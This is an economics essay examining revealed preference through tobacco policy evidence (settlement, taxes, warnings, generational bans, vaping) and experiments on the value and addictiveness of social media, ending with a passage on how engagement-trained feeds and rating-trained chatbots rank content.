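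The companies agreed to pay the states every year for as long as they sell cigarettes in the United States. The states expected to receive about $206 billion by 2025. In return, the states gave up future claims over the conduct at issue, but their citizens kept the right to sue, according to the Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*.

The agreement also barred the companies from using billboards, cartoon characters, branded merchandise, paid appearances in films and any marketing aimed at young people. It required them to dissolve three trade groups, pay for an anti-smoking foundation (now called the Truth Initiative) and publish the documents they had disclosed in the litigation, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*. Because the companies accepted these limits by contract, they cannot challenge them as violations of free speech, as they could a statute.

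The states could spend the settlement money on anything. The US Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 they allocated about 30% to health care, 23% to budget shortfalls and less than 4% to reducing smoking. North Carolina spent some of its share on equipment for tobacco farmers. Several states raised cash at once by selling bonds backed by future payments. Those payments shrink if people buy fewer cigarettes, so a state could lose money when its residents quit.

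Smokers paid most of the cost of the settlement. On the day it was signed, the two biggest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack. Americans were buying about 23 billion packs a year, so $206 billion over 25 years came to roughly 35 cents a pack. Each company's payment depends on how many cigarettes it sells, so the settlement works like a national tax. States also passed laws requiring companies outside the agreement to put a similar amount per pack into escrow, to stop them from undercutting the companies that had joined.

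Cigarette companies raised prices to cover the 1998 Master Settlement Agreement, so smokers who had been deceived about light cigarettes helped to pay for it. Higher prices were also one of the agreement's stated ways of reducing smoking. Between 1998 and 2019 American cigarette consumption fell by more than half, and the share of high school students who smoked fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019. The National Association of Attorneys General says the agreement had a profound effect, but states also raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking in bars and offices during those years, so the agreement can't account for the whole decline.

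### Taxes and prices

Price elasticity is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. In 2011 a panel convened by the International Agency for Research on Cancer put the figure for tobacco in rich countries between −0.2 and −0.6, with most estimates near −0.4. In 2003 Craig Gallet and John List had averaged 523 published estimates and got −0.48. At −0.4, a tax that raises the price of a pack from $8 to $8.80 cuts sales by 4%. About half of the reduction comes from people who quit or never start, and the rest from people who smoke less.

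More recent American research finds smaller effects. In 2014 Kevin Callison and Robert Kaestner compared adults in states that had raised cigarette taxes sharply with adults elsewhere, and concluded that it would take a tax increase of about 100% to cut adult smoking by as much as 5%. Part of the difference from the earlier result arises because tax is only part of the price. If tax makes up $3 of an $8 pack, doubling it raises the price by nearly 40%. With a price elasticity of −0.4, that should cut smoking by about 15%, which is still three times what they found. One explanation is that the people who still smoke after decades of rising prices respond least to them.

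Economists also used to believe that teenagers were far more sensitive to price than adults, because teenagers have less money and weaker habits. DeCicca, Kenkel and Alan Mathios followed American students from eighth to twelfth grade and reported in 2002 that higher taxes had little effect on whether the students started smoking. Taxes may still make young smokers smoke less.

Prices alone cannot explain the long decline. After inflation, a pack costs about three times what it did in 1965. With a constant elasticity of −0.4, tripling the price would cut sales by about 35%, but sales per adult fell by more than 80%. Even with an elasticity of −0.6, sales would fall by only about half. Higher prices may also have reduced smoking indirectly, since a person whose friends quit because of a tax is more likely to quit too.

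Sales figures also overstate the health gains. In 2006 Jérôme Adda and Francesca Cornaglia measured cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine, in American smokers. They found that when taxes rose, people smoked fewer cigarettes but drew more nicotine from each one, as many smokers of light cigarettes had done. Other economists have questioned how robust the result is.

### Advertising and warnings

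Partial advertising bans seem to do little. In a 2000 study of 22 rich countries, Henry Saffer and Frank Chaloupka found that comprehensive bans cut tobacco use by about 6%, while limited ones had little or no effect because companies moved their spending to advertising that was still legal. Jon Nelson, using similar data, found no effect even for strong bans once he allowed for other changes in demand. Countries that ban advertising are often ones where smoking is already becoming unpopular, so the effect of a ban is hard to isolate.

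The American ban on broadcast cigarette commercials may have backfired. From 1967 the Federal Communications Commission required stations that carried the commercials to give free airtime to anti-smoking messages. Annual consumption fell from 4,280 cigarettes per adult in 1967 to 3,985 in 1970. When the ban took the commercials off the air in January 1971, most of the free messages ended too, and by 1973 consumption had risen to 4,148. Other factors may have affected smoking in those years, but the cigarette companies had offered little resistance to the ban.

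The evidence on warnings is better, because researchers can randomise who sees them. In a trial published in 2016, Noel Brewer and colleagues put labels on the packs of 2,149 smokers in North Carolina and California for four weeks. Half got pictures of the damage smoking does, and half got the existing text warnings. In the picture group, 40% tried to quit, compared with 34% of the text group, and 5.7% had gone at least a week without smoking by the end of the trial, compared with 3.8%. The gain is real but small, and four weeks is too short to show whether it lasts. An American court had rejected the FDA's graphic warnings in 2012, before this trial.

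Australia went further and removed logos and colours from the pack. An analysis for its government attributed a quarter of the 2.2-percentage-point fall in smoking over the next three years to the new packs, which also had larger warnings. The change took effect nationwide on the same day, so the analysis relied on a prediction of what smoking rates would have been without it.

### Smoke-free places

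Legislators banned smoking in workplaces, trains and bars mainly to protect other people, but the bans also reduced smoking. Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz combined 26 studies in 2002 and found that in completely smoke-free workplaces the share of employees who smoked was 3.8 percentage points lower, and those who still smoked did so about three fewer times a day. The economists William Evans, Matthew Farrelly and Edward Montgomery had found a similar fall in 1999, and concluded that it was not explained by smokers avoiding employers with bans.

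These effects are large for a measure that leaves cigarettes legal and no more expensive. They are consistent with Bernheim and Rangel's model of cue-triggered smoking, but also with the simpler explanation that having to go outside makes smoking less convenient.

Some claims about the health benefits of smoking bans were too strong. When Helena, Montana, banned smoking in public places in 2002, heart attack admissions at the local hospital fell by about 40% in six months, but the town was small and had few admissions to begin with. A study covering all of England found that emergency admissions for heart attacks fell by 2.4%, or about 1,200, in the first year after its 2007 ban.

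### Age limits and help with quitting

Age limits work if shops enforce them and teenagers can't easily get cigarettes from older friends. When Britain raised the age of sale from 16 to 18 in 2007, smoking among 16- and 17-year-olds fell by about 7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 points among adults. Needham, Massachusetts, raised its limit to 21 in 2005. By 2010 high school smoking there had fallen from 13% to 7%, while in neighbouring towns it fell from 15% to 12%. Studies covering many American localities found smaller effects. Abigail Friedman and Rachel Wu estimated that local age limits of 21 cut smoking among people aged 18 to 20 by about 1.2 percentage points.

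Help with quitting has the strongest experimental support of any measure. A 2018 review by Cochrane, which pools medical trials, covered 133 trials of nicotine gum, patches and similar products, with more than 64,000 people. It found that these products raised the chance of quitting by about 55%. If 6 smokers in 100 succeed without them, about 9 succeed with them. Most people who use them still fail to quit, and only a minority of smokers use them in any one attempt, which limits how far they can reduce smoking in a whole population.

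Mass advertising reaches more people for less money. In the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's "Tips from Former Smokers" campaign, people with amputations and breathing tubes described their lives. In *America finally crushed smoking—then defunded the playbook*, Stobbe (2026) reports an estimate that the campaign helped more than a million Americans quit. He also reports that the Trump administration eliminated both the campaign and the agency's smoking office. Smoking rates respond slowly, so the fall in smoking to 9.1% in 2025 does not show that the cuts were harmless.

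The evidence is strongest for smoke-free workplaces, price rises and treatment, and weaker for partial advertising bans and small warnings. These measures can also reinforce each other. A smoker who can't smoke at work has more reason to buy a patch, and a teenager who never sees adults smoking indoors may be less likely to think smoking is normal.

### Laws that bar a generation

Some governments have tried to stop a generation from ever starting to smoke, going further than an age limit, which delays legal buying by a few years. In December 2022 New Zealand passed a law that would have barred shops from selling tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009. It would also have cut the number of tobacco shops from about 6,000 to 600 and reduced the nicotine in cigarettes to very low levels. The coalition that took office after the 2023 election repealed the law in February 2024, before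 its main parts took effect. The coalition's finance minister had said the tobacco revenue would help pay for tax cuts.

The repeal does not show whether the law would have worked. Daily smoking in New Zealand kept falling anyway, from 16.4% of people aged 15 and over in 2011/12 to 5.9% in 2025/26, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Health's *Smoking and vaping* (2026).

Britain adopted the idea in its Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law in April 2026. According to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*, from 1 January 2027 shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become, and adults may not buy it for them. The first people affected will turn 18 that day, so nobody who can already buy cigarettes legally will lose the right to. The government extended the under-18 sales ban to all vapes and nicotine products in October 2026, according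 to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Under-18 sales ban extended to nicotine products and all vapes* (2026). Gibraltar has a bill with the same birth date, according to the Gibraltar Broadcasting Corporation's *Disposable vapes and nicotine pouches banned as part of Smoke-Free Generation Bill* (2026). The Maldives began enforcing a similar ban in November 2025 for people born from 2007.

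No country has had such a law for long enough to measure its effect. In its first year, the British rule will do the same as raising the age limit from 18 to 19, so the evidence on age limits is a fair guide to its effect that year. Later it will differ from an ordinary age limit, and in 2050 shops will be able to sell cigarettes to a 42-year-old but not to a 41-year-old.

The law's critics object that it treats adults unequally and overrides choices that are theirs to make. Its defenders reply that few people choose to start smoking as adults. If so, the law takes little from a 41-year-old barred from buying cigarettes, who will probably never have acquired a taste for them. The defenders would be wrong about how freely adults choose cigarettes if many people started at 25 when first allowed to, but a permanent ban prevents anyone from observing whether they would.

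### Who still smokes

The official American figure of 9.1% comes from a government household survey (Norris, Bottoms-McClain and Adjaye-Gbewonyo, 2026, *Early Release of Selected Estimates*). Gallup, which asks a different question, found 11%, matching its record low (Brenan, 2026, *U.S. Marijuana Smoking at Record High, Cigarettes at Low*). In the United Kingdom, 9.8% of adults smoked in 2025, down from 20.2% in 2011 (Office for National Statistics, *Adult smoking habits in the UK*). The fall was steepest among people aged 18 to 24, from 25.7% to 7.2%.

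Agaku (2026), in *Tobacco Product Use among U.S. Adults*, counted 25.2 million American smokers in 2024, and their numbers are very uneven:

| Group of US adults, 2024 | Smoke cigarettes |
|---|---|
| Graduate degree | 2.9% |
| Bachelor's degree | 4.2% |
| High school diploma | 13.8% |
| High school equivalency certificate (GED) | 28.7% |
| Income at least four times the poverty line | 5.6% |
| Income below twice the poverty line | 15.8% |
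| Aged 18–24 | 3.4% |
| Aged 45–64 | 13.3% |

In 1974 about 44% of American adults who had not finished high school smoked, compared with 27% of college graduates. By 2024 the figures were 15.5% and about 4%. The difference between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to about 12, but the ratio grew from 1.6 to nearly 4. Most reports use the ratio, which tends to grow whenever a habit becomes rare.

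New Zealand has a similar divide between ethnic groups, with 13.9% of Māori smoking every day compared with 5.1% of people in the European and other group.

On a strict reading of revealed preference, poorer people smoke more because they enjoy cigarettes more or care less about their health. But they also have more stress, live among more smokers and have less access to treatment, and they succeed less often when they try to quit. Cigarettes were popular with every class when the warnings of the 1960s appeared, and the richest and best-informed smokers were the first to quit. This counts against defending cigarettes by appealing to their customers' judgement.

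Not all remaining smokers are heavily addicted. According to Agaku, about a quarter of American smokers smoke only on some days and average 3.2 packs a month, or about two cigarettes a day. The others average 21 packs a month.

### Who pays the tax

A tax of $2 a pack costs someone who smokes a pack a day $730 a year. That is nearly 5% of a $15,000 income and less than 1% of a $100,000 income. New York has some of the highest cigarette taxes in the United States. Matthew Farrelly and colleagues found that smokers there with household incomes under $30,000 spent almost a quarter of their income on cigarettes in 2010–2011, compared with about 2% for those with incomes over $60,000.

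Gruber and Köszegi gave the best reply to the complaint that tobacco taxes are regressive. They argued that poorer smokers respond more to prices and so gain the most from a tax if they have present bias. Gregory Colman and Dahlia Remler tested this with American data in 2008 and found that poorer smokers do respond more, but not by enough to make the tax progressive by the usual measures. With a price elasticity of −0.4, most poor smokers pay the higher price and keep smoking. Whether the tax is fair to them depends on what the government does with the money, and few governments return it to smokers.

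High taxes also create business for smugglers. In Australia, where a legal pack can cost more than A$40, illegal shops have spread across the country, selling cigarettes at prices last seen in the late 1990s. *Australian smoking and vaping rates fall yet again* (Chapman, 2026) cites national data showing that smoking is still falling, though many Australians infer from the illegal trade that it is rising. Chapman is a public-health researcher who has campaigned against smoking for decades, and the surveys rely on people admitting what they smoke. If the data are right, cheap cigarettes did not reverse the decline, which suggests that much of it no longer depends on price.

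The illegal trade hurts the government, whose tobacco revenue has fallen by more than half since 2020. The people who buy the cheaper illegal tobacco are disproportionately the poor smokers the tax was meant to deter.

### The move to vaping

Many people who would once have smoked now use e-cigarettes. In Great Britain, 9.9% of people aged 16 and over vape and 8.7% smoke. In New Zealand, nearly twice as many people vape daily as smoke daily. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, 14.8% use e-cigarettes and 3.4% smoke.

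E-cigarettes can help smokers to quit. In a British trial published in 2019, Peter Hajek and colleagues gave 886 smokers either an e-cigarette starter pack or nicotine replacement of their choice, along with counselling. After a year, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group were not smoking, compared with 9.9% of the nicotine replacement group. But 80% of the quitters in the e-cigarette group were still vaping, while 9% of those in the other group were still using nicotine replacement.

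Researchers disagree more about whether vaping leads teenagers to smoke. Teenagers who vape are more likely to smoke later, but they may be those who would have smoked anyway. Youth smoking has continued to fall in countries where vaping spread quickly, which is hard to explain if vaping leads large numbers of teenagers to cigarettes. This decline does not show that vaping is harmless, or that teenagers who now vape would otherwise have used nothing.

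Regulators have so far reduced smoking more than nicotine use. In 2024, 18.8% of American adults used a tobacco product, nearly twice the share who smoked. Agaku includes e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches in this category. Smoke does most of the damage, so many who use other products are much better off than they would have been with cigarettes. Their purchases are still weak evidence of how much they enjoy nicotine, since some, like the quitters in Hajek's trial, use it mainly to avoid going back to smoking.

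## Do people want the social media they use?

A smoker who buys a pack for $8 shows that it is worth at least $8 to her at that moment. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok charge nothing, so someone who opens one of them shows only that it is worth the time she spends on it. Economists estimate the benefit in dollars by offering people money to stop. The smallest payment a person would take to stop is her willingness to accept, and for a free service all of it counts as consumer surplus.

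### The price of a month without Facebook

In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) asked American Facebook users to choose between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a sum that varied from $1 to $1,000 between users. The researchers carried out the choices of one in every 200 users, and paid those who gave up Facebook only after checking that they had stayed off it. Because any choice might be carried out, users had nothing to gain by refusing a sum they would have been glad to take.

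The median user's price is the sum that half of users would accept. It was $48.49 in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017, though the margins of error were too wide to show that it really fell. The researchers also asked a larger sample of American internet users about giving up whole categories of service for a year, this time with no money at stake:

| Service given up for a year | Median payment wanted, 2017 |
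|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

At the 2017 monthly price, giving up Facebook for a year would come to $453, more than the $322 that people wanted for giving up all social media, Facebook included. One reason may be that only Facebook users answered the monthly question. The figures also vary widely with the method and the people asked. In a European laboratory, with real money, the median student wanted €536 to go a month without WhatsApp, €97 for Facebook, €6.79 for Instagram and nothing for Twitter. Averages run higher than medians because a few people name very large sums. In auctions with real payments, Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues (2018, *How much is social media worth?*) found that the average user wanted more than $1,000 to leave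 Facebook for a year.

Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2025) surveyed 19,923 American users for *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* and put the average value of a month's access at $101 for Facebook, $91 for Instagram, $87 for LinkedIn and $78 for X. Across all American users, that comes to between $53 billion a year for X and $215 billion for Facebook. Fewer than 1% of respondents wanted more than $1,000 a month to give up access, but their answers matter for the totals. Some of them probably earn money from their accounts.

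Both surveys give Zuckerberg some support, since people who spent more time on a platform wanted more money to leave it. Time spent is a proxy for value if value means willingness to accept. But a pack-a-day smoker would also want more money to stop for a month than someone who smokes twice a week, partly to make up for withdrawal. To tell how much of the payment reflects benefit, we need to know whether heavy users want to use social media as much as they do.

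### An experiment on digital addiction

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested this in *Digital Addiction* (2021) on about 2,000 American adults in the spring and summer of 2020. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that did not mention phones or social media. Each participant installed an app, Phone Dashboard, that recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The researchers tracked Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants spent an average of 153 minutes a day. They call all of this social media, although 44 of the minutes were ordinary web browsing.

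They offered a randomly chosen quarter of the participants money to cut down for three weeks. The payment worked out at $2.50 for each hour not spent on the six apps. People who got the offer used the apps 56 minutes less a day than the others, a fall of 39%. More than a third of their use was therefore worth less to them than $2.50 an hour. This group still used the apps 19 minutes less a day in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. Using the apps less had weakened the wish to use them, as you would expect if the apps are habit-forming.

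Participants learned about the payment three weeks before it began. In Becker and Murphy's model, people would start cutting down at once, because a weaker habit makes the money easier to earn. In those three weeks, participants cut down by only about 12% as much as the model predicts, even though they correctly forecast that the payments would have a lasting effect. They seem to have understood their habit without taking it into account.

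The researchers also let a randomly chosen 60% of participants set daily time limits on their own apps, which took effect the next day. They were not paid to do so, but 89% set limits tight enough to reduce their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits at the end of the experiment. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks, although about half of that time went to other apps on the phone. On average, they were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks.

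Like the Filipino smokers' deposits, these limits would be pointless for a consistent planner. Far more people took them up than signed a deposit contract, but a limit was a much weaker commitment. It put no money at risk, and most participants could override it, some immediately and others after a wait of up to 20 minutes.

### Where the 31% comes from

Allcott and colleagues combine these results in a model to estimate how much people would use the apps if they had no trouble controlling themselves. A payment of $2.50 an hour cut use by 56 minutes a day, or about 22 minutes for each dollar. The limits cut use by 24 minutes a day in the first three weeks, as much as a payment of about $1.09 an hour would have. The model therefore treats temptation as a hidden subsidy of $1.09 for every hour on the apps.

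Habit then enlarges the effect. According to the estimates, someone who uses the apps one minute less every day comes to want them about half a minute less. That half-minute reduction leads to a further reduction of a quarter of a minute, and so on, until the original cut has roughly doubled. The 24 minutes become 48, which is 31% of the 153 minutes.

About half of the 31% is therefore an extrapolation. If habit worked as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown during the experiment, but it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes in the final week. However, the estimate would be higher if the researchers had not assumed that the limits removed all temptation, which they surely did not, and it rises when they reweight the sample to resemble American adults. The effect also varies greatly between people. *Digital addiction*, a later summary by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026),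 reports that poor self-control adds less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

The other 69%, about 105 minutes a day, is what participants would have chosen for themselves in advance. The revealed preference argument is much stronger for this use, because people endorse it when they are not holding the phone. But it may not all be good for them. People can plan to use something that makes them anxious. The model also takes everyone else's use as fixed, so an hour spent keeping up with friends counts as freely chosen even if the person wishes her friends would log off.

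The monetary loss from overuse is small because the excess minutes are the ones people value least. In the model, the loss is $4.62 per person over three weeks, close to the $4.20 that participants would pay for the limits. For all American users, the loss is about $20 billion a year, compared with the $53 billion to $215 billion that Aral and colleagues estimate for each platform. This estimate of the loss excludes any harm that builds up over years.

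### Do people feel better when they leave?

Participants who received the payments reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, which is enough to move someone from the middle of the group to about the 54th percentile. They mostly reported better concentration and less distraction, and the researchers detected no change in happiness, anxiety or depression.

Before the 2018 American elections, Allcott, Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. These users gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations. Several weeks after the payments ended, they were still using Facebook about a fifth less than the control group. Before the experiment, the median user had wanted around $100 to leave for four weeks, even though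 leaving slightly improved users' well-being on average.

The largest test took place before the 2020 election, when Meta and outside academics ran a set of experiments. More than 35,000 people took part, according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out* (2025). *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who deactivated their accounts for six weeks with people who did so for only the first week. Compared with the one-week group, an index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and by 0.041 among those who left Instagram. The Facebook gain seems to come from people over 35 and the Instagram gain from women under 25, though the researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory.

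Both groups spent the first week off Facebook, so the comparison misses any benefit from that week. It also covers the last weeks of a bitter election campaign, when staying off Facebook may have been unusually restful. Participants could switch to other apps, so the experiment measures life without one platform. These limits make the effect hard to generalise, but with so many participants we can be fairly confident that a few weeks away has a small positive effect on average.

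The large payments people demand to give up social media are still evidence that they value it, even if giving it up slightly improves their mood. They may care about news, invitations and family photographs that don't make them happier. But the experiments leave open another explanation for the payments. Someone who deactivates Instagram on her own still lives among people who use it, and she may want compensation for being left out.

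### Paying for everyone to leave

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether American college students wanted the social media they used. In the summer of 2023, the researchers asked participants who used TikTok or Instagram how much they would want to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept using theirs. They then asked how much users would want if the other participating students at their university had also been asked to deactivate for money. Finally, they asked how much users would want to be paid, or would pay, to have every participating student deactivate, themselves included, rather than keep things as they were.

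The most recent figures are in Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*:

| Average for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users want, to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users want, to leave when others also have an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Users would pay, for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Users and non-users together would pay, for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

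An earlier draft had somewhat different numbers. The summary in the Becker Friedman Institute's *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* gives $59 for leaving TikTok individually and $28 for having everyone leave, and *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) still quotes these figures.

Suppose a campus without TikTok is worth $0 to the average user. She would pay $24 to get there from the present situation, so using TikTok along with everyone else is worth −$24 to her. She would want $55 to quit on her own, so being off TikTok while the others stay on it is worth −$79. She keeps using it because −$24 is better than −$79. An economist who asked only the usual question, how much she would need to be paid to quit, would record a $55 benefit from TikTok, even though she wishes it were gone. For Instagram, the same calculation gives −$6 for using it and −$53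 for being off it while the others stay on.

She is in a product market trap. Unlike the present-biased smoker, she is not making a mistake, and a time limit on her own phone would only make her worse off. Non-users lose as well. The TikTok averages and the sizes of the two groups imply that non-users would pay about $64 each to have everyone leave. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who wished the platforms did not exist why they stayed, 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as the main reason.

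The $39 is harder to explain, since it seems odd that people want money to give up an app they would pay to abolish. The researchers suggest that people enjoy having something others lack. TikTok also shows many videos by strangers, which remain entertaining when classmates leave.

As a check, the researchers asked users of navigation apps the same questions. These users wanted substantial payments to give up the app even if everyone else would lose it too, and only 5% said they would rather live in a world without it. Hostility to technology or confusion about the procedure therefore doesn't fully explain the students' answers.

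### How far to trust the trap

Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed undergraduates, who are among the heaviest users of social media and among the people most exposed to what their classmates do. In the final samples, 72% of users were women. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey agreed to take part, and those who refused probably valued the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 57% of those who agreed said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 39% of those who refused. The weighted average is about 47%, which is still very high for a product that people use every day.

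The choice about deactivating accounts across the whole campus was also much more hypothetical than the choice about quitting individually. The researchers promised to do this only if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university, and the company that supplied the participants had registered on average only 7% of undergraduates at the universities concerned. Participants in the Instagram survey thought there was a 45% chance that the mass deactivation would happen. Those who thought it more likely were more negative about the platform, which suggests that a more realistic choice would not have reversed the result. Still, most had never lived on a campus without Instagram and had to guess what it would be like.

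The two ways of asking also give different results for TikTok. By the money measure, 60% of its users would be better off if everyone left, but only 33% said they would prefer a world without it. For Instagram, the figures are 46% and 57%. Some of the researchers have since founded Nomo, a company that organises collective breaks from social media, so they now have a commercial interest in the finding.

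Aral and colleagues give a different reason for caution, estimating that a user's own connections account for only 8% to 24% of a platform's value to that user. If entertainment from strangers makes up most of the rest, many adults may simply like what they watch. But the researchers' survey held other people's presence on the platform fixed, so it could not detect a trap. Until someone repeats the collective question with older people and real consequences, the evidence shows that a trap is possible and fairly common among American students, but not how many of the world's users are in one.

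### Is heavy use an addiction?

Allcott and colleagues use "addiction" in the economist's sense, meaning habit formation combined with poor self-control. Doctors also require signs such as compulsion and continued use despite serious harm. The DSM-5, the manual American psychiatrists use for diagnosis, recognises only one addiction that doesn't involve a drug, gambling disorder, and has no diagnosis for social media. The World Health Organization recognises both gambling and video gaming disorders, so neither classification requires an addiction to involve a chemical like nicotine.

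Psychologists who think that social media can be addictive usually rely on questionnaires. Mark Griffiths, who has studied gambling for decades, breaks addiction into six components: salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification, tolerance, withdrawal, conflict and relapse. When Allcott and colleagues asked their participants questions based on these components, 84% said they often or always experienced at least one of the milder signs, such as using the phone longer than they intended. That figure is a doubtful measure of addiction, because hardly any disorder affects 84% of adults. The more severe signs, such as losing sleep or trying and failing to cut down, still affected 41%.

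Critics say that social media addiction scales treat ordinary enthusiasm as a symptom. In 2021, Liam Satchell and colleagues reworded such scales to ask about spending time with friends in person, and by the usual scoring 69% of respondents were addicted to their friends. Estimates of how many people are addicted to social media also depend heavily on the cut-off. Cecilia Cheng and colleagues pooled surveys from 32 countries and got about 5% with a strict definition and about 25% with a loose one.

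Users can also mistake a habit for an addiction. In a 2025 study of American Instagram users, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood found that 18% thought they were at least somewhat addicted, but only 2% had symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. They argue that the label itself does harm, because people who believe they are addicted feel less able to change. That is a reason to use the word carefully, but it doesn't show whether people use Instagram more than they want to, since someone can lose 48 minutes a day to poor self-control without having any disorder.

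By the strict estimates, a minority of users seem to meet something like the criteria that Koop applied to nicotine. With several billion users, even 2% would be a very large number of people. Researchers lack evidence that a questionnaire score identifies people with a distinct illness rather than, for example, people with depression who use their phones a lot.

### Are teenagers worse off?

The experiments described so far involved adults, and the participants in the digital addiction study were 34 on average. Allcott and colleagues think that teenagers may form habits more easily and be less aware of them, which would make their findings an underestimate for teenagers. They add that teenagers may gain more from social media, since they depend on it for company and entertainment.

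The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a main cause of a collapse in teenage mental health. In an American government survey, the share of girls aged 12 to 17 who had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from about 12% in 2011 to 29% in 2021. Most girls that age got smartphones during the same decade. The developmental psychologist Candice Odgers, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, replied that many researchers have looked for large effects and found small, mixed or no associations. She thinks young people who are already struggling use social media more, and that blaming the platforms distracts from causes such as poverty and violence.

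Much of the argument is about correlations, which can't show whether distress or social media use came first. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use accounts for at most 0.4% of the differences in their well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had almost as negative an association with well-being. Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge objected that this analysis combines Instagram with television and homework, and girls with boys. When they and two colleagues looked only at girls and social media, the association was considerably stronger.

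Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin got around this by using Facebook's gradual opening to American colleges, one group at a time, between 2004 and 2006. They compared students at colleges that had just gained access with those at colleges still waiting. An index of poor mental health rose by 0.085 standard deviations after Facebook arrived. Their method captures the effect on a whole campus, including students who never joined, so it is the natural counterpart to the trap experiment. But they studied college students rather than children, and Facebook then hardly resembled the video feeds that teenagers watch now.

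Experiments that ask people to cut down could settle the direction of cause, but psychologists disagree about how to interpret them too. Christopher Ferguson pooled about two dozen of these experiments and found an average effect that he could not distinguish from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that he had combined very short studies with longer ones. People who give up social media for a day or two may feel worse, as smokers do in the first week after quitting, and Haidt and Rausch found that longer studies tended to show an improvement.

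Very few experiments include children. In a Danish trial published in 2024, researchers asked families to hand in their smartphones and limit leisure time on all screens to three hours a week per person. After two weeks, the children had fewer emotional and behavioural difficulties than children in families that carried on as usual. Only 89 families took part, everyone knew which group they were in, and the children were rated by their parents, who had also cut their own screen use. The result is encouraging for supporters of restrictions, but it provides little evidence about social media in particular because the limit covered all screens.

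How children use social media may matter more than how long they use it. Yunyu Xiao and colleagues followed 4,285 American children from about age 10 and reported in 2025 that nearly a third showed increasingly compulsive use of social media over the next few years. By the end of the study, these children were about twice as likely to show suicidal behaviour as those with low compulsive use. Total screen time at age 10 did not predict suicidal behaviour. If the finding holds up, measured engagement is a poor guide to harm as well as to benefit, though compulsive use could just as easily be an early sign of distress as a cause of it.

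In 2023 the US Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, warned that nobody could yet conclude that social media was sufficiently safe for children. Later that year, a committee of the National Academies looked at the same research and concluded that it did not show that social media had changed adolescent health across the population. The two statements are compatible, because Murthy wanted evidence of safety before children use a product, while the committee was looking for evidence of harm.

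Part of the dispute is also about averages. An average loss of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that every teenager is very slightly worse off, which would hardly be worth a parent's attention. It could also mean that one in twenty is worse off by a full standard deviation and the rest are unaffected, which would be serious harm to one or two children in every classroom. Readers cannot tell which is true from a survey that reports only the average.

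## Does heavy use of AI systems show that they help their users?

People usually cite popularity as evidence that a finished product is good for its users, but the designers of many AI systems rely on the same inference when they build the product. A social media feed chooses posts by learning what people have clicked, watched and shared, and developers train chatbots partly on which answers users rate highly. Both kinds of system give people more of whatever they responded to, on the assumption that people respond to what is good for them. If that assumption is wrong, the system will keep giving people more of what they respond to even when it isn't good for them.

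### How a feed learns

According to Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a typical feed works in four steps. Software removes posts that break the platform's rules, narrows the remaining millions to about 500 that might interest the user, scores each one, and reorders the list so that, for example, one person's posts don't fill the top. The score is a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do. A simplified version is

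score = 1 × chance of a like + 3 × chance of a comment + 10 × chance of a share + 4 × expected viewing time

minus deductions for clickbait, low-quality news and fake accounts.

Suppose a user has a 50% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo, a 10% chance of commenting on it and a 1% chance of sharing it. Leaving out viewing time, the photo scores 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.9. She has only a 5% chance of liking an insulting post about a politician, but a 10% chance of commenting on it and a 10% chance of sharing it. That post scores 0.05 + 0.3 + 1 = 1.35, so it appears above the photo.

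Brown objects that people want some things without wanting to want them, and that a feed which relies on clicks and viewing time gets very little information about which things these are. The deductions for clickbait show that platforms accept part of this point, since clickbait is by definition something people click on.

Learning from behaviour can still serve people well. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, cite a large field experiment in which personalised rankings gave customers much more consumer surplus than a single bestseller list, though some gained far more than others. They worry that popularity doesn't reflect how burdensome a recommendation is for a particular person to follow. For example, someone may cross town through heavy traffic to a highly rated restaurant and wish she had gone to the café nearby.

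### A feed for two selves

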